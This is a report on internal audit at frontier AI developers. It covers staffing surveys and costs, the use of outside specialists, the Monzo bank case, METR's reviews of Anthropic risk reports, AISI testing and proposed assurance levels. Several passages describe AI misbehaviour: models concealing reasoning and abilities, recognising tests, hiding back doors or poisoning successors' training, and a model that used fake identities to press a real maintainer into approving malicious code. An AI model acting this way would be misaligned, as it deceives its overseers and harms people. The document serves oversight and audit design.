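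In a 2025 survey of internal audit leaders in North America and Europe, only 28% were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. *Top takeaways from 2026 Focus on the Future* (Chambers, 2025) reports this result without giving the number of respondents. The survey's sponsor, AuditBoard, sells audit software and has a commercial interest in auditors feeling unprepared. Chambers, a former chief executive of the IIA, is an adviser to the company. In the same survey, 63% of organisations had not formally defined their appetite for AI risk or a framework for governing AI, which leaves auditors with few criteria to audit against. The respondents were thinking about their organisations' use of AI, so the share who could confidently audit a biological-weapons evaluation is presumably much smaller than 28%.

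The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud*, also produced with AuditBoard, surveyed 373 North American audit leaders in late 2025. Of these, 62% considered their function unprepared or minimally prepared to detect fraud committed with AI, such as fake invoices, and 55% named a shortage of skilled staff as an obstacle. 83% planned to use more AI in their own work over the following year. Respondents who knew most about this kind of fraud rated the risk at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for those who knew nothing about it. If auditing AI is similar, some of the confident 28% may be confident because they don't yet know what is difficult about it.

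In a survey of 271 North Americans for the Foundation's *2026 Risk in Focus*, conducted between April and June 2025, 53% put digital disruption, a category that includes AI, among their organisation's five biggest risks. Only 43% put it among the five areas that took most of the auditors' time, up 11 percentage points from a year earlier. The Foundation suggests a lack of audit skills as one possible reason for the gap.

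### Training auditors in AI or researchers in audit

ISACA teaches AI to auditors through its AAIA credential, which is for professionals who already have a strong understanding of auditing, according to its *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA*. The insurer MetLife also trains auditors in AI, on a smaller scale, with separate training in "Using AI" and "Auditing AI", according to the IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities* (July 2026). In the second, auditors practise on a real case by testing the basic controls in the company's AI policy.

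Auditors who move into AI work already know how to gather evidence, write findings that hold up when challenged, and stay polite with managers who withhold information. A workshop can teach them to test whether staff followed an AI policy, but it is unlikely to teach them to judge whether evaluators drew out a model's full ability. That judgment depends on long experience of trying to get models to perform tasks.

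Machine-learning researchers who move into audit are used to improving a test, and have to learn to judge it against agreed criteria, report the problem and leave somebody else to fix it. They also have to obtain records directly instead of trusting a colleague's account, and keep notes that a stranger could follow. A good CAE could probably teach most of this in two or three audits, which is much faster than an accountant could become an experienced evaluator. But researchers may share the evaluators' assumptions, may have to wait before auditing their former team's work, and may find the job dull and leave.

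The best mix of skills depends on the audit plan. In the sample plan for the fictional developer, the audit of cyber evaluations takes 100 of the 390 days. If the rapid review also concerned an evaluation, evaluation work would take 140 days, or 36% of the plan. Another 190 days go to test environments, weight security and incident response, which suit an IT auditor who knows security. The remaining 60 days, for release approvals and follow-up, need mostly ordinary audit skills. The two auditors should therefore be one former evaluator and one IT auditor, because two IT auditors would have to decline the hardest part of the evaluation audit, while two researchers would spend most of the year on work that others do better. The team would still lack a biologist, so the CAE would have to find one elsewhere when needed.

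In Illinois, the outside firms that will audit large developers must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The safety expertise and the audit training can therefore come from different people.

### AI systems as audit tools

AI can read far more than a small team can. When Anthropic looked for incidents like those in its cybersecurity tests, it searched about 481 million records. A person reading one record every second, without sleeping, would need about 15 years.

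In the IIA's article on upskilling, John Romano of the accounting firm Baker Tilly says he has seen audit teams use AI agents to compare invoices with purchase orders, check signatures, mark up the documents and summarise their steps. At his own firm, agents ask managers for records and ask again if something is missing. At an AI developer, an agent could search a year of the evaluators' messages for unanswered objections.

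A model can also help with skills the auditors lack. An auditor who had never heard of statistical power could ask a model whether a study of 40 novices was large enough, get the formula above, and have a statistician check it in five minutes. Relying on a model is riskier for the threat scenario, because an auditor who knows no biology cannot tell a good answer from one that only sounds plausible.

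There is plenty of evidence that auditors use AI, but very little on whether it improves their audits. In the Foundation's survey, 35% used it extensively for planning and 35% for reporting, but only 19% for fieldwork, where auditors gather and test evidence. The IIA's article consists of practitioners' accounts, and Chartered IIA's *Artificial Intelligence and Internal Audit*, written with the software vendor Diligent, draws on a roundtable and four cases of adoption. These accounts can give a CAE ideas, but testing whether auditors find more problems with AI would require giving the same records to auditors with and without it and counting what each group missed.

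### Checking a developer with its own model

The IIA's *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors* reminds auditors to follow their organisation's rules on approved tools and data. At a frontier developer, the approved tool will usually be the company's own model. This is reasonable because the model may be the best available, and the company would not want to send its release records to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share with auditors directly.

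If auditors review tests with the same AI model that the evaluators used to write or grade them, the model may overlook the same flaws. The staff under audit may also be able to change the model's instructions or read the auditors' questions. Auditors can hardly rely on the model's own answers to find out whether it is hiding its abilities.

The auditors can reduce these problems by using the model to find evidence and never to clear anyone. Suppose they give it 10,000 messages about releases and ask for unanswered objections, and it flags 60. The auditors read all 60 and find that 40 are real. They don't have to trust the model about the messages it flagged, but it is hard to know which objections it missed.

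They could read 50 of the other 9,940 messages at random. If they found no objections, the formula from the invoice example would give an upper bound of about 4.5% at 90% confidence, so the model could still have missed nearly 450 objections. A better test would be to write 50 realistic objections and hide them in the auditors' copy of the messages before the search. If the model flagged all 50, the same formula would give an upper bound of about 4.5% on the share of similar objections it misses. At that rate, a model that found 40 real objections would have missed at most about two.

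This works only if the invented objections resemble the real ones. An engineer worried about a release but afraid of annoying the research lead may write only "are we sure about this?", so the auditors should include some messages like that. They should also control the model's version and instructions themselves, and repeat the search with another developer's model running on the company's computers. The second model may be weaker, and it may miss some of the same messages if its training was similar. But it is less likely to share the first model's blind spots about its own developer's work.

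## Staff, budget and the use of outside specialists

AI tools can save a small audit team some time, but people still have to interview the evaluators, test the evidence and argue with managers. How many people a chief audit executive (CAE) can spare for AI models depends largely on the team's other work. At most listed companies, the largest part of that work is testing financial controls.

### How large audit teams are

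In the Internal Audit Foundation survey that also covered reporting lines, 45% of heads of internal audit considered their funding mostly or completely sufficient in 2025, down from 53% a year earlier. The share who considered it insufficient rose from 22% to 30%. Heads of department rarely think their budgets are too large, but the share of audit functions that lost staff also rose, from 11% to 18%. Among listed companies outside finance, it doubled from 13% to 26%, although another 26% added staff.

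An AI developer that has just raised billions of dollars does not have to follow this trend, but a CAE who comes from one of these companies may ask for too little.

The table shows the average number of internal auditors by size of company. The figures are full-time equivalents and include people from outside firms.

| Employees | Listed companies outside finance | Financial services |
|---|---|---|
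| 5,000 or fewer | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 13.8 | 51.0 |
| 10,001 to 50,000 | 23.6 | 104.6 |
| Over 50,000 | 81.7 | 320.0 |
| **All sizes** | **21.0** | **23.1** |

### What 7.7 auditors do all year

Suppose the fictional developer is a listed company with fewer than 5,000 employees and the average number of auditors, 7.7. Suppose also that it divides their time in the same proportions as the audit plans that listed companies outside finance reported to the Internal Audit Foundation.

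| Area | Share of the plan | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Financial reporting, including Sarbanes-Oxley tests | 34% | 2.6 |
| Cybersecurity and IT | 16% | 1.2 |
| Operations | 12% | 0.9 |
| Compliance with other rules | 9% | 0.7 |
| Other financial areas | 6% | 0.5 |
| Risk management | 6% | 0.5 |
| Everything else, including fraud, suppliers and governance | 17% | 1.3 |

The survey had no separate category for AI models, so some companies may have counted them under IT or operations. Others may have used "other risk category not listed", which took up 1% of the plan, or about 15 working days a year for this team. The shortest audit in the sample plan for the fictional developer, on release approvals, would take 40 working days.

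These are averages across industries, and manufacturers were the largest group of listed companies in the survey. The shares of the audit plan also come from companies of every size. A developer with simple accounts might need fewer than 2.6 people for financial reporting, while one preparing its first Sarbanes-Oxley assessment might need more. In either case, a developer that hires a team of typical size and gives it the usual work will have almost nobody left to audit its models.

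### How many people model audits would take

A minimal programme might consist of one audit a year at each level: the model, the systems around it and the governance of the company. The sample plan allows 100 days for cyber evaluations, 80 for incident response and an assumed 40 for release approvals. With the plan's 195 working days per auditor, and another 20% for supervision, review and follow-up, the three audits would take:

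(100 + 80 + 40) × 1.2 / 195 = 264 / 195 ≈ 1.35 auditors

The average team spends about 240 days a year on cybersecurity and IT. The three audits would take 24 days more than that, leaving no time to check the company's ordinary computer systems. If the audits took 50% longer, as they might in the first year, the developer would need two people.

Even this programme would leave large gaps, because its only model-level audit covers cyber evaluations. The sample plan, which has more system-level audits, takes 390 days. Adding 100 days each for biological-weapons evaluations, evaluations of autonomous behaviour and the classifiers that block dangerous requests would bring it to 690 days, or the work of about 3.5 auditors. With 2.6 people on financial reporting, that would leave 1.6 of the 7.7 staff for everything else in the company.

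The developer should therefore add three or four people to an ordinary audit team instead of expecting the existing team to audit the models as well. This is close to the three to five staff that Schuett suggested. The added staff could still audit each subject only once a year, and the company may release several new models in that time.

### Why banks have more auditors

Financial services firms have many more internal auditors than other listed companies in every size category above 5,000 employees. Among firms with 5,001 to 10,000 employees, those in finance average 51.0 auditors and other listed companies 13.8, though the exact ratio is uncertain because only 99 financial firms of all sizes took part in the survey. The averages across all sizes are close, at 23.1 and 21.0, because the survey includes many small financial firms.

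Regulation is probably the main reason. A bank's supervisors expect auditors to cover particular subjects, and they can penalise the bank or its auditors if the work is poor, as the Wells Fargo case showed. The *Internal Audit Charter* (2025) of Monzo, a British digital bank, lists duties that include doing work regulators require, checking the bank's reports to regulators and sharing information with them. In the year to March 2026, the bank's auditors also reported on whether it followed the rules on pay, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2026* (2026). A technology company can decide whether to do most of this work. Large banks also handle a great deal of money in many places, so they would probably have sizeable audit teams even without regulators.

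Small financial firms have only about one more auditor than listed non-financial companies of the same size, but they devote 13% of their audit plans to financial reporting, compared with 34% at the listed companies, perhaps because many of the financial firms are not listed. If the 13% share holds for financial firms with up to 5,000 employees, they have about 7.7 auditors for all other work, compared with 5.1 at the listed companies. A developer could also free auditors for other work by moving its Sarbanes-Oxley testing to a separate team in the finance department, and the chief audit executive would then be free to audit that team.

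More auditors do not guarantee better audits. Wells Fargo had about 1,100 of them, and they did not test the controls that mattered most.

### The price of an evaluator

Experienced auditors are easier to hire than people who can judge a dangerous-capability evaluation. Monzo's job advertisement *Internal Audit Manager* (August 2025) offered £80,000 a year and share options for auditing conduct and compliance. Its undated advertisement *Technology Audit Manager* offered about £72,000 and benefits for auditing the bank's technology platform, information security and data.

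An AI developer's CAE has to compete for evaluators with the company's own research teams. Suppose the fictional developer pays its evaluators £240,000 and its audit managers £80,000. No evaluator will move to internal audit for £80,000. If the CAE matches the research salary, one evaluator will cost as much as three audit managers and may earn more than the CAE. Human resources will probably object that this breaks the department's pay scale, but the developer should pay the higher salary anyway, because three more audit managers could not do the evaluator's work.

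Hiring a specialist by the day may be cheaper. Suppose the evaluator costs the company £300,000 a year including taxes and benefits, and an outside specialist charges £2,500 a day. The outsider is cheaper for up to 120 days of work a year:

£300,000 / £2,500 = 120 days

Evaluation work in the sample plan takes 100 to 140 days, so an employee and an outside specialist would cost about the same. The employee would be the better choice, because an outsider must spend some of those days learning how the company works. If the auditors need a biologist for only 20 days, an outsider would be the better choice, because the work would cost £50,000 at the same daily rate and a full-time biologist would have little to do for the rest of the year.

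### Employees, outsiders or both

A company can employ its own internal auditors, outsource the whole function, or combine the two. In the combined arrangement, called co-sourcing, the internal audit function stays in charge and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues compare the three arrangements for AI developers, and the table summarises their reasons.

| | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
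|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The board can protect the team, but the public may not trust a company to check itself | Outside experts take part in the most important audits | The auditors have no career at the company, but their firm may want to sell it other services |
| Expertise | Staff know the company well, but may lack audit experience or specialist skills | Employees know the company and specialists know the subject | The firm knows audit methods and other companies, but may not understand the models |
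| Security | Sensitive material stays inside the company | The CAE can limit what outsiders see | The company must share much more, or restrict the audits |
| Cost | Salaries are fixed, and the team takes time to build | The company pays for a small team and for specialists when it needs them | The function can start quickly, but fees are high and contracts need renewing |

Gomez and colleagues rate co-sourcing best for expertise and flexible cost, and in-house audit best for security. They rate co-sourcing and outsourcing equally high for independence. They call for more research on which arrangement suits developers best.

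Their ratings for independence partly measure how independent the auditors look. They cite surveys in which people trusted outside assurance more than a company's own, but an outside firm whose contract is soon up for renewal may be less critical than an employee whom only the board can dismiss. Appearances still matter to a company that wants the public to believe its audits, but a board that only wants to know the truth should care more about who hires the auditors and who can dismiss them.

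The security argument against using outside specialists is strong if a developer sends them its files. It is weaker if they work in the same clean room as the employees and cannot copy what they see. They will still leave knowing where the safeguards are weak, and their next client may be a competitor.

Co-sourcing can reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive material from the specialists. The CAE might examine it alone and then answer the specialists' questions. Monzo's charter similarly allows the bank to restrict highly sensitive information to its head of audit. This works for material such as a confidential complaint about an executive, but it works badly for the results of a biological-weapons evaluation, because the CAE needs the specialist's help to judge them.

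### How Monzo built its audit team

Monzo has used all three arrangements. Gomez and colleagues describe its internal audit as fully outsourced at first. In the year to February 2020, the bank created a new internal audit function with its own charter and appointed new internal auditors, according to its *Group Annual Report 2020*.

A year later, an employee led the function and the accounting firm KPMG supplied the team. Monzo's *Group Annual Report 2021* (2021) sets out a plan to bring half the team in-house over the next 12 months and the rest by the 2023 financial year, if the expected benefits appeared. By the *Group Annual Report 2022* (2022), the bank had reached the halfway point and still intended to keep a budget for outside experts whose skills were too expensive to employ permanently. Gomez and colleagues describe the function as largely in-house by 2024.

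This order has advantages for a young company. KPMG could provide trained auditors and a tested method while the bank was still recruiting. The head of audit worked for the bank, so someone inside was responsible for the plan and for following up old findings as the team changed. But the post did not always have a permanent holder. Monzo appointed an interim head in the 2022 financial year, and had both an interim and a permanent head in the year to March 2026. Because the post can change hands, a developer that relies on its CAE's memory of past events should also make sure the CAE keeps written records.

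Every year, Monzo's audit committee reviewed the internal audit function's performance and, separately, the relationship with KPMG. It also commissioned a quality assessment from another accounting firm, PwC. In the latest year, the committee considered the function's resources appropriate and was satisfied with its independence and effectiveness.

Whether the move to a mixed team improved the audits is less clear. In July 2025 the FCA, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, fined Monzo £21.1 million for weak controls against financial crime. Some of the staff who monitored transactions lacked the necessary experience or training. The law firm Mishcon de Reya dates the failings from October 2018 to June 2022, a period that includes both KPMG's work and the move to a mixed team. The auditors may have missed these problems or reported them to managers who were slow to act. The case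 shows that a fast-growing company can build an internal audit team in a few years, but not that the team will prevent such failings.

An AI developer could copy Monzo's method for ordinary audits by having an accounting firm test access controls and approval records while the chief audit executive recruits staff. But Monzo could buy its main expertise from a large firm that had audited many other banks, and no firm has comparable experience with frontier developers. Most people who understand dangerous-capability evaluations already work for the developers or for the few organisations that test models for them.

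### A permanent CAE who hires specialists

Gomez and colleagues conclude that a developer gets the most flexibility from an internal chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. This is the best arrangement for most developers, mainly because their staffing needs vary. They need someone all year to maintain the audit plan, notice when it goes out of date and check whether managers have fixed old problems, but they may need a virologist for only three weeks.

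A permanent chief audit executive (CAE) also makes clear who is responsible. If several specialists each examine one part of a release, they may all report that their part was sound without anyone noticing that the evaluators tested a different version from the one the security team protected. The CAE has to connect their findings and give the board one conclusion. This takes enough technical knowledge to notice when two reports conflict, which is another reason to employ at least one former evaluator.

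The contract matters as much as the choice of specialist. The CAE should settle these points before the work starts:

- what question the specialist has to answer, and what evidence they may see;
- who decides on the final wording and rating of a finding;
- whether the audit committee will receive the specialist's own report as well as the CAE's summary;
- how soon the specialist must be available if the company needs a rapid review.

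The third point guards against the CAE softening a specialist's findings. If an outside expert concludes that an evaluation is worthless and the CAE writes in the summary that it "could be improved", the directors should be able to compare the two. The last point is easy to forget, but a developer that starts looking for an expert the week before a release may find that they are all busy, possibly with a competitor's release.

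### Specialists who also sell evaluations

The main problem with using outside specialists is that the people best qualified to audit evaluations often run evaluations for the same developers. Irregular, for example, tests models' hacking ability and also built the environments in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations. If Anthropic's auditors had hired Irregular to review the safety of cyber tests, Irregular would have been reviewing its own work. Even a specialist who had no part in the tests might hesitate to criticise a research team that could later offer them a much larger contract.

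Financial auditing has dealt with this problem by limiting what an auditor may sell to a client. Monzo's audit committee must approve any non-audit service from its external auditor, EY. Fees for these services may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. EY provided no such services in the 2021 and 2022 financial years.

The same limit would exclude many of the specialists a developer might want. Suppose a firm charges £200,000 a year for help with internal audits. Under a 70% cap, it could sell the developer no more than £140,000 of evaluations. A firm with a £2 million evaluation contract would give up the audit work rather than lose most of that contract.

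Monzo could keep its advisers separate because it had enough firms to choose from. Between 2020 and 2022 it used each of the four largest accounting firms for a different job, with EY as external auditor, KPMG for internal audit, PwC to assess the internal auditors and Deloitte for advice on pay. An AI developer would struggle to find four separate organisations that could judge a test for sabotage, and some of those it found would already work for it.

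Until there are more specialists, a developer can apply a narrower rule. Nobody should audit an evaluation, test environment or safeguard that the company still uses if they helped to design, build or run it, however long ago. The audit committee should see how much the specialist earns from the rest of the company. The CAE should choose the specialist and pay them from the audit budget, so that the research team cannot end the contract. A non-profit should have to disclose its interests too, because even one that charges nothing may depend on the developer for early access to new models.

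Under this rule, a firm that tests a developer's models for hacking ability could still audit the developer's biological-weapons evaluations, if it had the skills. The firm would not be reviewing its own work, but it would still be under pressure to keep the developer as a customer. For the most important evaluations, the CAE could reduce that pressure by asking a university researcher with no contract at the company to review the same evidence separately. If the firm and the researcher reached different conclusions, the board should see both.

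## What outside assessors do at frontier developers today

Some of the outside specialists a chief audit executive (CAE) might look for already work with the company. Research and safety teams invite outsiders to test models and criticise risk reports, and governments run their own tests. Some assessors spend ten days with a model and others spend months inside the company, but people tend to call all of this work auditing.

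An auditor judges something against criteria, decides what evidence to collect, and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. Only some of the work that outside assessors do at frontier developers today meets that definition.

| Kind of assessment | What the outsider examines | What the conclusion covers | Is it an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The model | What the model did in the tests | No, it is a measurement |
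| Government testing | The model, and sometimes its safeguards | Abilities, behaviour and weaknesses | No, for the same reason |
| Review of a risk report | The developer's written argument that a risk is low | Whether the evidence supports the argument | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's system for managing AI | Whether the system meets the standard | Yes, but of management |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over customers' data | Whether the controls are well designed and work | Yes, but of data protection |
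| Compliance review | Records of decisions under the safety framework | Whether staff followed the framework | Yes, if the reviewer can choose the evidence |

METR (2026) describes a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR could use the model for ten business days and read its reasoning, and it ran a few tests of its own. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR called its assessment preliminary. This kind of second opinion is useful, but there was no agreed standard the model had to meet.

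Outside assessors follow established standards when they certify a developer to ISO/IEC 42001 or issue a SOC 2 report. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, covering matters such as policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A certification body checks whether the company's management system meets it. The standard also requires the company to audit its own system at planned intervals, so a certified developer must have someone doing internal audits, though that person need not report to the board. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on the controls that protect customers' data. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

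Assessments against these two standards best fit the word "audit", but they give a board the least information about frontier model risk. Neither standard requires anyone to find out whether a model can help build a weapon. The company also proposes the scope, so a SOC 2 report might cover the service that customers use and leave out the research computers that hold the model weights. Brundage and colleagues call this a "boundary mismatch", in which a company protects its product well but its trade secrets badly.

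In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks much of the talk about "auditing" is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

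This objection is strong for tests and risk reports but weaker for reviews of compliance with a safety framework, because the framework supplies the criteria. Anthropic has committed to such reviews, and some laws are starting to require them.

### Two reviews of one risk report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) called the report a pilot because Claude Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold for which the company expected to need such a report. The company asked its own alignment stress-testing team and METR to review the report, and published both reviews.

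The report considered nine ways a model could do this kind of damage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or hiding back doors in code. It argued that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the reviewers worked. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of the risk report, and soon afterwards a draft of the internal review. METR also received sample data from earlier tests. It then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions METR's review would depend on. These included that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability and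 that METR knew about every surprising innovation affecting what the model could do.

The checklist led Anthropic to discover an error. Developers read a model's written reasoning to look for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out and act on it anyway. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The company then revised parts of the report.

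People with full access to the facts made a mistake in a written answer, and a single follow-up question exposed it. This is the best evidence in the case that outside review is useful.

METR had less success checking the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's written answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR managed only one interview before it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. A company that tried to deceive the reviewers could probably have succeeded.

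METR agreed that the risk was low. Its final review listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctively", without writing anything down. The model might also recognise tests in the same way, so its good behaviour in them was weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR considered this unlikely for such a limited model.

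The stress-testing team had access to all the information the report's writers had, according to a talk published as *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. It checked their facts, reanalysed many of the results and wrote a critique that disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. In its introduction to the three documents, Anthropic wrote that the report's writers largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that it had published without waiting for a consensus.

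The internal team saw more than METR did, but its members were judging colleagues in their own research organisation. METR's staff had no such ties and had to rely much more on what the company told them. The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR read the internal review near the start of its own work and both teams depended on Anthropic's records.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

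A year later, METR did a much larger project at Anthropic. It wanted to know how much faster the company was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing the research. If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities could arrive before the safeguards are ready.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or nearly 140 working days, compared with 100 for the longest audit in the sample plan for the fictional developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the data as "unprecedented access". The data included measures of the different stages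 of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Calculation | Recent growth, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
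| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

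Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research.

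Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. The public has to trust how METR weighs evidence that experts interpret differently.

Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions. Publishing details of how to train models more efficiently would help its competitors and could speed up the development that worries METR. But this reason does not apply to sharing the details with the company's own directors. Brundage and colleagues want boards to receive full, unredacted audit reports, and regulators to receive them in some cases. A CAE could make sure the board sees METR's unredacted findings by putting them on the audit committee's agenda.

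METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic withdrew the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, and METR could do no more than disclose this. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let AI auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without an adequate reason.

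Even with all this access, METR estimated a quantity rather than auditing compliance. The estimate mattered mainly when METR compared it with what Anthropic had told the public.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had discussed the same acceleration in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR was able to read the report's private version.

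Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

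The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is 1.5%, and nobody can measure research progress that precisely. Members of the public would have concluded that the company was safely below a factor of two, and only readers of the private version would have learned that it might already have exceeded that factor.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In November, Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

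An internal auditor could have found this problem before publication, since checking whether a public report fairly summarizes the private version takes no knowledge of machine learning. METR's review came out on 5 November, more than two months after the misleading sentence was published. A CAE could routinely make this comparison before every risk report is published and give the audit committee a list of the places where the public version is more reassuring.

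METR had been more critical of the equivalent section in Anthropic's February report, finding in May 2026 that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the report depended substantially on evidence outsiders could not see. METR is therefore willing to publish an unfavourable verdict on a company whose cooperation it needs, but it has no power to make the company write a better report.

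The August report also contains a short section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model may well spot a weak argument, but it is far from independent of the company that trained it.

### A government test that reached a real programmer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designs its own tests and is not paid by the developers. One of those tests went wrong in 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to press a real person into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Anthropic's account. The person was a maintainer on GitHub, a code-sharing website where maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

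A questionnaire would not have produced this finding, because it concerned what the model did when given a realistic task and the means to carry it out. Järviniemi and colleagues followed it up by recreating the situation and reading the model's reasoning. Most outside evaluators could not have done this. Brundage and colleagues found that most had only ordinary user access at the end of 2025, while a few government institutes had been able to read models' reasoning and some internal documents. They credit AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with finding problems that developers then fixed before release.

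The incident also shows that an assessor can itself create a risk. AISI investigated a failure in its own test, which is the same conflict of interest that outside assessment is supposed to remove. For the private firms and non-profits that do this work, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, that could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. A government institute like AISI would need an equivalent.

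Government assessors are independent of developers but not of the government. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172* that the US government told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI could still warn a developer privately, but a board would have to ask for the government's test results to compare them with its own.

### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for turning this mixture into a profession is the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. They define frontier AI auditing as work in which a third party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so testing a public chatbot without that access does not count as auditing, however skilled the tester is.

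The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would also cover the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, an auditor might correctly find that the main chatbot is safe while engineers use a more capable model internally with fewer restrictions.

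The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. A higher level means that the auditors take less on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can use | What could still get past them | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its reasoning, some documents and key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
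| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also decision records, past incidents, computing records and interviews across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including the weights and staff messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also physical inspections at short notice and tests of the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

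The level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, whether those conclusions are good or bad for the company. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditors could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

At AAL-1, the auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, attack its safeguards, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. They could then report that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model. AAL-3 auditors would watch major training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other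 to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026. They expected AAL-3 to be possible in early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest, and only if large investments began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but even AAL-3 would be cheap for a company that can raise $81 billion in one share offering.

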